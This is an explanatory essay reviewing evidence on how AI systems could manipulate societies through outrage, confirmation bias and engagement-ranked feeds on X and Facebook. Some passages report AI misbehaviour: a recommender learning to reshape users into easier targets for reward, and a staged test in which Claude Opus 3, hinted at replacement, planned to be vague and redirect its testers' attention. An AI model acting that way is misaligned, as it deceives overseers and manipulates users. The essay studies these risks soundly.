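# How AI systems could manipulate societies through cognitive biases and social media, and what the evidence shows

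## What it means to manipulate a population through its biases

People make some errors of judgement repeatedly and in directions that psychologists can predict. Social media platforms make money from attention, and posts that trigger these errors tend to attract it. A capable AI system, or a group of people using one, could in principle work out which appeals provoke a reaction, produce them in quantity, and use the platforms to spread them to millions of people. Researchers have tested many parts of this process separately, but it is much harder to establish whether the whole process works on a society.

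A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to notice, judge or remember things in ways that depart from what the evidence warrants. Random mistakes largely cancel out across a million people, but a bias pushes most of them the same way, which makes it useful to anyone who wants to influence a crowd. Platforms measure engagement by counting likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent, and they count shares made in anger too. *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes how Facebook's own researchers found that the company's ranking system prioritized posts that drew reaction emojis, especially the angry face. The company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content.

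### Persuasion, manipulation and a disputed case

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" to mean changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), instead uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as the harmful part of it. Simon's narrower sense is more useful here because it keeps a separate word for honest argument. However, most "persuasion" experiments measure how far opinions moved, and that measurement alone cannot show whether good reasons or a trick moved them.

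Even with definitions, it is hard to say what counts as manipulation. Suppose a surgeon thinks a patient should have an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose surgery more often when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, so the surgeon leads with the survival rate. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, sorts most theories into three families, which give different answers in this case. If manipulation is influence that escapes the target's notice, the surgeon is probably manipulating the patient, since few patients notice the effect of the wording. If it is a form of trickery, the case for calling this manipulation is weaker, because the figure is true and the patient believes nothing false. If it is a form of pressure, the surgeon is not manipulating the patient.

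Defenders of the surgeon point out that one of the two figures has to come first. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. That does not excuse a man who uses the crowding to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

The dispute over the surgeon's use of the survival rate also arises when a political campaign shows people a stream of accurate crime reports, picked because they are frightening. Fact-checking cannot settle it, because every report is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice. Posing as a thousand citizens is clearly manipulation and publishing a signed article with its evidence is clearly persuasion, but much emotional political content falls somewhere between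 the two.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the "process harm" of any attempt at manipulation, which disrespects the target's reasoning even if it fails, from the "outcome harm" that occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the target. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, so counting these techniques is a poor way to estimate their effect.

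### Four tendencies a campaign could use

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. Outrage bias is the tendency to notice, share and reward this anger, so an infuriating post has an advantage over a dull correction.

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, trusting and remembering evidence that fits what one already believes. The Centre for Future Generations, in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, points out that people are inclined to find content credible when it is matched to their inferred profiles.

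Status competition is rivalry for esteem within or between groups, and likes, shares and follower counts publicly show who is winning it. Someone who sees the harshest people on their own side get the most approval has a reason to sound harsher too.

Fear contagion is the spread of alarm from person to person, including to people who never encountered the original threat or report. A rumour that a shop is running out of flour can empty its shelves even if the stockroom was full that morning.

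Status competition is a motive and fear contagion is a social process, so neither is strictly a bias. They belong with biases here because both can lead people to treat things like applause or a neighbour's alarm as evidence, though these may be poor guides to the facts.

### Who would be doing the manipulating

In the simplest case, a government, a campaign or a gang of fraudsters uses an AI system as a tool to write messages, run accounts or hold conversations. The people using the system intend the manipulation and are responsible for it.

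A platform's ranking system, which is itself an AI system, can also manipulate users without anyone intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain that training gives a system an incentive towards any behaviour that raises its reward. Suppose a system that recommends videos earns reward whenever a user keeps watching, and its training adds up those rewards over weeks. Each recommendation affects both what the user watches now and what kind of viewer they become, so the system can raise its total reward by turning the user into someone who is easier to keep watching. It may still not learn to do this if it has too little data or capability, and outsiders can rarely check because companies keep these systems private. However, platforms have had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down the rankings, which Carroll and colleagues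 count as some evidence that systems do learn such behaviour.

An AI system could also manipulate people in pursuit of a goal that neither its developer nor its user chose. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, worries that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world by itself. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when its behaviour makes sense as planning towards some objective, so saying that an AI has a goal implies nothing about an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an example in which researchers told the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then hinted that they would replace it. The model's written reasoning ended with a plan to be vague and redirect their attention. The test was staged and involved only a handful of messages, which is far from influencing a population.

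The person being manipulated may be unable to tell these cases apart. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and a chatbot could fit that definition because its operator gave it secret instructions or because its training went wrong. The cases can also combine, as when one group's AI-run accounts post a frightening rumour and a ranking system spreads it because readers react, even though the people who built the system have never heard of the group.

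### Five steps from a message to a public event

Any campaign to manipulate a population has to complete five steps. It must reach people, hold their attention, change a belief or a feeling, get some of them to pass the message on, and alter a collective outcome such as a vote or a panic. Older theories also divide persuasion into steps. The social psychologist William McGuire identified twelve in how people process a persuasive message, beginning with exposure and attention, according to The Communication Initiative. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step version from political science, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it.

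Most laboratory studies test whether a message changes beliefs once it has reached people and has their attention. Researchers ensure both by paying participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot. This is a sensible way to isolate the message's effect, but it leaves out getting people's attention, which Simon considers harder than making an AI system persuasive. Cheap text is of limited help here because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, putting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

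A campaign loses people at each step between posting a message and changing minds, and these losses multiply. In an invented example, a campaign targets 10 million voters, its posts reach one in ten of them, one in five of those people stop to read, and one reader in 20 changes their mind. The campaign persuades 10,000 people, or 0.1% of its target, even though its message had a respectable effect in the laboratory.

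The number of people persuaded could grow again if each convinced person passes the message on and convinces more than one other. But people whose beliefs change don't always pass the message on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The chatbots could move average belief substantially in both directions. When participants composed mock social media posts, however, the conversations against the theory improved those posts a good deal, while the conversations promoting it had little effect. Mock posts are only a stand-in for real ones, but the result shows that beliefs can change without a matching change in what people share. People can also forward a rumour they only half believe.

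Changing people's intentions may not change what they do or the outcome. After conversations with a partisan chatbot, about one in 25 American respondents switched the candidate they said they would vote for, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. The effect of a small shift also depends on how close the outcome already is to tipping. A swing of one percentage point can decide a tied seat but won't change the result in a safe one. A bank run may need only a few frightened depositors to start, because others will withdraw their money when they see the queue, whether or not they believe the rumour.

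### How to read the evidence

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, observes that AI systems already out-persuade expert human debaters in written conversation, yet seem to have much less influence in the world. Both findings can hold partly because of how researchers obtain and report them.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, randomly assign them a message or a conversation, and then question them. A field experiment also uses random assignment, but studies people as they ordinarily use a platform or product. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) combined elements of both in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a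 single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The inference is reasonable, but the two treatments differed in more than setting. The stealthy treatment depended on people raising the subject, and some of them may have barely mentioned it.

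Random assignment allows either design to support a causal claim. Without it, a finding that heavy users of a platform are angrier about politics than light users could mean that the feed angered them, that angry people seek out the feed, or that a political crisis drove both. The Centre for Future Generations also argues that a single variable such as "screen time" combines so many kinds of people and use that it will produce a small average effect even if some users suffer serious harm. A small average effect therefore doesn't prove safety, but it isn't evidence of harm either, since researchers would also find one if there were little harm to detect.

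Units cause as much confusion as study designs. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers in the group studied. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. Percentage points measure the change in the share of people who give a particular answer, so a rise in support from 40% to 45% is 5 percentage points. No fixed formula converts one unit to the other, because a yes-or-no count registers only people who switch answers, and their number depends on how many were already close to switching. In Kalla's experiment, the stealth effect was 0.034 SD and the open conversation's effect was 0.36 SD. The open conversation looks about ten times as strong in SDs and about twenty times as strong in percentage points, though rounding may account for some of the difference.

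Similar numbers can also measure different things. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for a set of pro-immigration policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. That figure is close to Kalla's 0.36, but on one of those policies it went with a rise in support of about 13 percentage points, compared with Kalla's 21. (Those chatbots did no better than campaign videos, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models beat standard campaign advertisements.) A study of more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom found an average shift of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Simon describes this as going from mildly opposed to lukewarm; it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

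The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI systems' effect was 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation and 1.9 when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. The smaller figure is more relevant to a campaign that talks to voters months before polling day.

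## How engagement ranking chooses what people see

On the large platforms, who sees a message depends mostly on feed ranking, the automatic ordering of posts by predicted engagement or another score. Some sorting is unavoidable. Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) has users who write about 400 million posts a day and read a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The sorting rule matters to anyone hoping to manipulate a population because it can give their message an audience they did not have to pay for.

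### From a few thousand posts to 35

X has published much of the code behind For You, its default feed. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, written with AI help, follows one request through the August 2026 version of the code from start to finish.

When someone opens the app, X's servers gather a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others come from strangers whose posts look promising given what the person has reacted to before. A model then estimates how likely this particular person is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link and so on, about sixty predictions in all. Some of them concern reactions nobody hopes for, such as tapping "not interested", blocking the author or reporting the post. The code multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

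score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The Σ means "add this up over every action". Unwelcome actions have negative weights, so a post that many people would hide loses points. If the predictions are accurate, the score is the average number of points the post would earn each time X showed it to someone like this user.

Before using the scores, X reduces them to 75% for posts from strangers and to 62.5% for a second post by the same author, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Another stage thins out similar posts. X runs a final check on the top 50 for content it won't show, and 35 reach the reader, with advertisements in between.

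The reader's reactions then affect which posts they see next. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that the version released in January 2026 used the last 128 posts a user had engaged with. If a user spends an evening arguing about immigration, this therefore changes both which posts the system collects the next day and how it predicts the user will react to them.

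The ranking formula gives a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted report a weight of −234. JOPR points out that these weights apply to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to the number of likes or reports it has received, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes is a misreading. The large weight on reports partly makes up for how rare they are, since a small one would hardly affect the ranking.

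### A photograph against a quarrel

Suppose the system is ranking two posts for one user. The first is a photograph of a restored bridge. The second accuses everyone who opposed the repairs of hating the town. The probabilities below are invented. The weights for likes and replies are the ones JOPR found in the August code. The "not interested" weight for the same month comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's releases by a user named Mick.

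| Action | Weight | Photograph | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 6% → 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 5% → 0.250 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.2% → −0.086 |
| Score | | 0.107 | 0.194 |

If X showed each post to a thousand similar people, the photograph would collect 200 likes and ten replies, and the quarrel 60 likes and 50 replies. Twice as many people would hide the quarrel as would hide the photograph. The quarrel would still rank well above the photograph, because a reply has ten times the weight of a like. The formula doesn't account for the tone of replies, so a furious reply adds as much as a congratulatory one.

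If the reply weight drops from 5 to 1 and everything else stays the same, including the posts and the users' tastes, the photograph scores 0.067 and the quarrel scores just below zero. The photograph overtakes the quarrel once the reply weight drops below about 2.8.

Raising a weight can have the same effect. In July 2026 X began to favour posts between people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, explained in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) that replies had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers. JOPR found that the August code gives an original post by such a mutual contact a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. If a mutual contact posted the bridge photograph, it now scores 0.257 and ranks above the quarrel.

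Bier later said in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. He described the July change as a "15x boost" for friends' posts and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. But according to JOPR's account, the code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which only quadruples it. Bier also didn't say how he measured the drop in ragebait. His admission about the cause is more useful evidence, since he had run the product and had no obvious reason to invent it.

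### The weights companies have used

Facebook's best-known set of weights dates from 2018. That January, *Bringing People Closer Together*, by the head of News Feed (Mosseri, 2018), announced that the company would predict which posts people might want to interact with and prioritize those that started conversations. It gave no numbers. Those came out three years later in leaked documents, which *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described in the Wall Street Journal. In the points system for "meaningful social interactions", a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers.

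Facebook said it made the change for its users' well-being. It also had a commercial reason, since comments, likes and reshares had all declined through 2017. After the change, comments fell more slowly and time spent on the platform went down, as the company had predicted. An "engagement" feed therefore maximises whatever mix of reactions the company puts in the formula, and need not maximise hours of use.

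After the ranking change, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of its posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. The post drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or fighting about race, while the company's articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar view from internal data, concluding that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices louder. The company's spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which is true but doesn't contradict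 the data scientists' conclusion.

Facebook later changed several of these weights. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that emoji reactions had been worth five points since 2017. By September 2020 they were worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked material. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. The announcement didn't give the size of the change, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, has not made its current weights public.

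Twitter published its own ranking weights in 2023. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* relayed an early reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that a revision halved the reply weight to 13.5. A reply still had 27 times the weight of a like. On likes and replies alone, the bridge photograph would have scored 0.235 under the revised weights and the quarrel 0.705.

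These figures are out of date. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned at the time that platforms adjust their weights often, and X then went years without updating the public code. The versions it released in 2026 describe a different system. In xAI's own description, *X algorithm*, one large model built on the same technology as its Grok chatbot makes all the predictions. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August release added the weights, but X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them.

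The weights have continued to change since August. According to Mick's reading of the code from early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. If the ordinary reply weight was still 5, the quarrel would still outscore the photograph, by 0.181 to 0.136, but its lead would be about half what it was. X has also begun labelling posts that try to attract replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies to these posts do not count, but Mick could not confirm that the last setting needed for this was turned on.

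Predicting what a given person will see requires the model that produces the probabilities and the posts available that day, as well as the published weights. The weights do show how much influence a rare reaction can have. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies recorded among X users in 2024. If all the other reactions were likes and the predictions matched these frequencies, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the points under the revised 2023 weights and about 40% under those of August 2026.

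### What ranking did to Twitter feeds in 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what Twitter's ranking favoured in practice. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in shuffled order, judging what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted tweets like it in their feed. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis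 in advance.

Milli and colleagues report that the two feeds differed most in anger. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and political tweets alone expressed 0.75 SD more. Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing side, each by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents by 0.17 SD. Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness, but anger increased the most. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that readers would feel happier and less angry, which they based on the theory that a company wants its customers to come back.

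Overall, people liked the ranked selection of tweets slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the system was good at predicting what people would react to, but for political tweets this differed from what they said they wanted.

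People may have given those answers because wanting calm, informative politics sounds better. That is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, however, because the same people asked for plenty of hostility as long as it was aimed at their opponents. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the attacks became much less common, and people did not see more of their own side. This was a simulation on about twenty tweets per person, about half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform choosing among thousands might get a different result.

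The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and participants rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate the tweets' content, and its ratings showed the same overall pattern, which makes it less likely that oversensitive readers produced the result. The more serious limit is that X has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues audited. The changes in feeling they measured were also reactions to single tweets, so longer experiments are needed to test whether ranking changes lasting opinions.

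### How much is ranking and how much is choice

People choose whom to follow, and many choose angry accounts. Older studies found that emotional posts got more engagement, but most of them could not separate the effect of the ranking from the audience's own behavior. Research on YouTube had the same problem. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, though many observers had thought YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

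Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed of the same followed accounts, which holds the follow list constant. In a hypothetical case, one in five posts from the accounts a woman follows attacks the other party, but two in five posts in her ranked feed do. The ranking seems to have doubled the share, though she may enjoy the attacks and might have picked those posts herself if she had the patience to read everything. This is why Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet separately. A chronological feed also has its own slant, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. If that is a news agency posting a neutral headline every ten minutes, almost any ranking will look emotional by comparison.

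The comparison can also understate the ranking's effect, because the woman's chronological feed may already contain some of its influence. She may have found half of her angry accounts through the ranked feed, and others may have turned harsher after seeing harsh posts do well, as the Polish party said it had. A seven-week experiment with about 5,000 American users in 2023 supports the first possibility. It found that X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, whose posts kept appearing after the users switched to the chronological feed, according to Giglietto in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

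Epstein and colleagues narrowed the comparison further by studying only posts from accounts that users already followed. For 715 American X users in September and October 2024, they examined which of these posts the ranking promoted into the For You feed. This meant that neither the users' choice of accounts nor posts from strangers could explain the result. A language model labelled the posts by the values they expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared these with the values each user claimed to hold. The values expressed by followed accounts correlated moderately with users' own values, at 0.30 on average, while the values favoured by the ranking had a slight negative correlation, at −0.15. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

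Their explanation is that people like and repost what they agree with but often reply to what they object to, so weighting replies heavily brings them more of what they object to. This fits the formula and Bier's later admission. But the evidence on users' own reactions came from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and the researchers did not vary the reply weight. In an article for a general audience, republished by Stuff, they call the weighting of replies a "smoking gun", but the paper is more careful and leaves the causal test to future work.

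Posts from followed accounts are also becoming a less natural baseline for measuring the effect of ranking. According to *The Missing Link*, only 17% of what people see on Facebook and 7% on Instagram now comes from friends or accounts they follow. When most of a feed comes from strangers, it is not obvious what the user would have seen without the ranking.

The right baseline depends on the question. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with the chronological one, which suits a user deciding whether to switch because it describes what would change on their screen. A regulator who wants to know how ranking has affected public debate needs a comparison that is much harder to make, with a similar society whose politicians, publishers and users had never adapted to a ranked feed.

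## Outrage: why moral anger spreads and how it could be used

A ranking system can only promote what somebody has posted, and people post plenty of angry messages without a campaign prompting them. An AI system that exploited outrage would draw on motives its targets already have.

### Why people express outrage

Moral outrage differs from ordinary annoyance, such as a complaint that the train is late again. An example of outrage is a post demanding prison for the rail directors who took bonuses while the line deteriorated.

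One purpose of outrage is to punish wrongdoing and deter more of it. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, argue that this helped small groups cooperate, because members noticed and punished cheats. Online, the same instinct can lead thousands of strangers to send angry replies to someone who made a bad joke, while a thief in a village would face only a few dozen angry neighbours.

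It is unclear whether online anger deters anyone. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examined 2,341 cases in which a platform displayed a correction on a misleading post. After the correction appeared, the replies disputing the post became angrier in some cases but not in others. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how the corrected users' posting changed afterwards. Because the study compared angrier criticism with calmer criticism, it does not show what these users would have done without any criticism.

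People also express outrage to show which side they are on, and this can work even if the wrongdoer never reads the post. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) found that others saw partisans who shared messages with moral and emotional language as more strongly committed to their party, but also as less open-minded and less worth talking to across party lines. Outrage therefore seems better suited to rallying people who already agree than to converting opponents.

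### Whether moral language makes posts spread

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) found that posts with more moral-emotional words get more shares, a pattern they called "moral contagion". They collected 563,312 messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional ones. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for factors such as the author's number of followers. The words include "compassion" as well as "kill" and "protest", so moral contagion covers more than outrage.

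In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) ran the same kind of analysis on six other collections of tweets, on subjects from the MeToo movement to Brexit. Before any adjustments, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them. The team then invented a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", that having more X's, Y's and Z's makes a tweet spread. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections and, taken alone, was a better predictor than moral-emotional words in five.

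Burton and colleagues used the letters to show how easily a meaningless pattern can pass a standard statistical test when the dataset is large and messy. Longer tweets, for example, contain more of every letter, and people may share them more for reasons unrelated to spelling. Researchers also have many defensible ways to analyse such data. There is no agreed rule, for instance, on whether to leave out a tweet with 100,000 retweets when the typical tweet gets none. When the team tried dozens of combinations of these choices, the estimated effect of moral-emotional words ranged from negative to positive.

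Their test also had a weakness, because four of the six collections lacked some of the information that the 2017 study had adjusted for. The team could repeat the original analysis exactly on only two. The effect held up for tweets about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election but disappeared for tweets about COVID-19.

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested the effect again in a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages and found 15% more shares per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. The published average was 13% more shares per word, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%, according to a post by their co-author Jay Van Bavel (2025). The 20% that Brady and colleagues reported in 2017 is at the top of that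 interval.

The effect compounds with each word. At 13% per word, a post with three such words would get 44% more shares than an otherwise similar post with none (1.13 × 1.13 × 1.13 = 1.44). At the ends of the confidence interval, the increase would be 19% or 73%. A post that would have had 1,000 shares would gain about 440, but one that would have had two would still have fewer than three.

The new work answers several of the objections. Because the analysis was registered in advance, the researchers had much less freedom to choose whichever version gave a result. The evidence that the pattern extends beyond the original three topics is also much stronger with 27 studies than with one. The finding doesn't depend on word lists either, because Brady and colleagues found moral contagion again when they used GPT-3.5 to assess the messages' moral-emotional content.

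Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, used a language model to re-label the tweets from both the 2017 study and the critique. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine collections, and in four of them it was associated with roughly three times as many. These multiples are for moral framing after accounting for moral-emotional wording, so they are not comparable with the 13%. The project is unfinished, and it is unclear why the estimated effects grew so enormously when the language model was only slightly more accurate than the best word list, agreeing with human labels 72% of the time compared with 70%.

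None of these analyses can show that moral language causes people to share posts. A police shooting, for example, gives people a reason both to use moral language and to share the news, so the two would occur together even if the wording made no difference. Ranking could also contribute, since a feed that ranks posts by predicted replies may show angry posts to more people.

Five experiments with 2,498 participants give better evidence of a cause. Brady and Van Bavel found that including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more inclined to share them. This answers part of the causal objection, but participants only said what they would share. The 13% refers to actual shares on social media platforms, and how much of it is due to wording remains unknown.

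Anger may also make people less careful about what they share. PsyPost's *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news* describes experiments in which participants prompted to feel moral anger became more willing to share headlines from low-credibility sources. Prompting disgust had no such effect. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers consider the relationship between misinformation, outrage, and the sharing of content* covers research on Facebook and Twitter in which misinformation sources evoked more outrage than trustworthy news sources did. A false accusation may therefore spread more easily, both because it makes people angrier and because angry people may check it less.

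### Which grievances spread

An average of 13% can include topics on which moral language has no effect on sharing or even reduces it. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, found such differences in 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They measured how reposts changed with each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters, while the American studies used a simple word count.

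| Type of event | Example or subject | Change in reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of front-line officials | A police officer kicks a student | +33.7% |
| Education governance | Disputes over rules and policies | +3.7% |
| Gender-based violence | Assault, harassment, discrimination | −15.6% |

Li and colleagues explain the difference by who or what people blame. People tend to get angry when they can hold a particular person responsible, and are more likely to feel sympathy when the fault seems to lie with a system. Gender-based violence involves both kinds of blame. On that topic, moral words that expressed fear were associated with 31.4% more reposts, although moral-emotional words as a whole were associated with fewer.

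The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary who was to blame, and the three groups of events differ in many other ways. Only 17 events concerned gender-based violence. Censorship may also have affected the figures, since Li and colleagues expect Chinese moderators to tolerate anger at one official more than anger at a whole system. Ordinary users gained the most reposts from moral-emotional wording, while verified accounts gained few or lost some, perhaps because audiences expect institutions to sound measured.

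A post can also provoke outrage without expressing it. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, studied ragebait on Japanese X. Their example is a post asking why people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing. A search for angry words would miss this post. The researchers trained a classifier on labels from a language model and applied it to 17.4 million posts from October 2022 to June 2023, of which it flagged 6.4% as ragebait. Ragebait was more common in subjects such as politics, discrimination and public health. It spread faster than other posts and drew more anger, fear and disgust in reply.

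The 6.4% figure is rough because whether a post is ragebait depends partly on what its author intended. Two people who labelled a sample of 200 posts agreed on only 78.5% of them. The data are also old enough that humans probably wrote nearly all of the posts, so they show how much ragebait a platform can contain without AI.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

People whose outraged posts get likes may go on to express more outrage. To test this, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a classifier to recognise outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. That is about a quarter of a tweet more for someone who normally posts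 ten outraged tweets a day.

Brady and colleagues argue that small daily effects can build up over time and across a network. That is possible, but the effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, which suggests that it levels off as users learn what their audience likes. The effect also seems fairly specific to outrage. Among politically engaged users, feedback had a smaller effect on negative posts in general than on outrage, and among other users it had no detectable effect on negative posts.

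A long-running scandal could produce the same pattern, by bringing people likes one day and giving them more to be angry about the next. The result held after the researchers adjusted for events on particular days, but it was still a correlation, so they added two experiments with 240 participants. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021) describes the set-up. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets on a simulated version of Twitter. Three quarters of the tweets shown to one group expressed outrage, while the other group saw no outraged tweets. Participants then repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes and shares as possible. The outraged tweets received more on average, and both groups chose them more often over time. Participants who had started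 with the angry feed were also more likely to pick outrage, which suggests that they had learned from other people's posts what was normal there.

This is good evidence that people can learn to express outrage for approval. It is weaker evidence of how strongly they do so in ordinary life, because the researchers had told participants to seek approval and most users also care about other things. On Twitter itself, likes made less difference to users in ideologically extreme networks. Outrage was already common there, so users may have relied less on likes to learn what was expected.

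### Why crowds look angrier than they are

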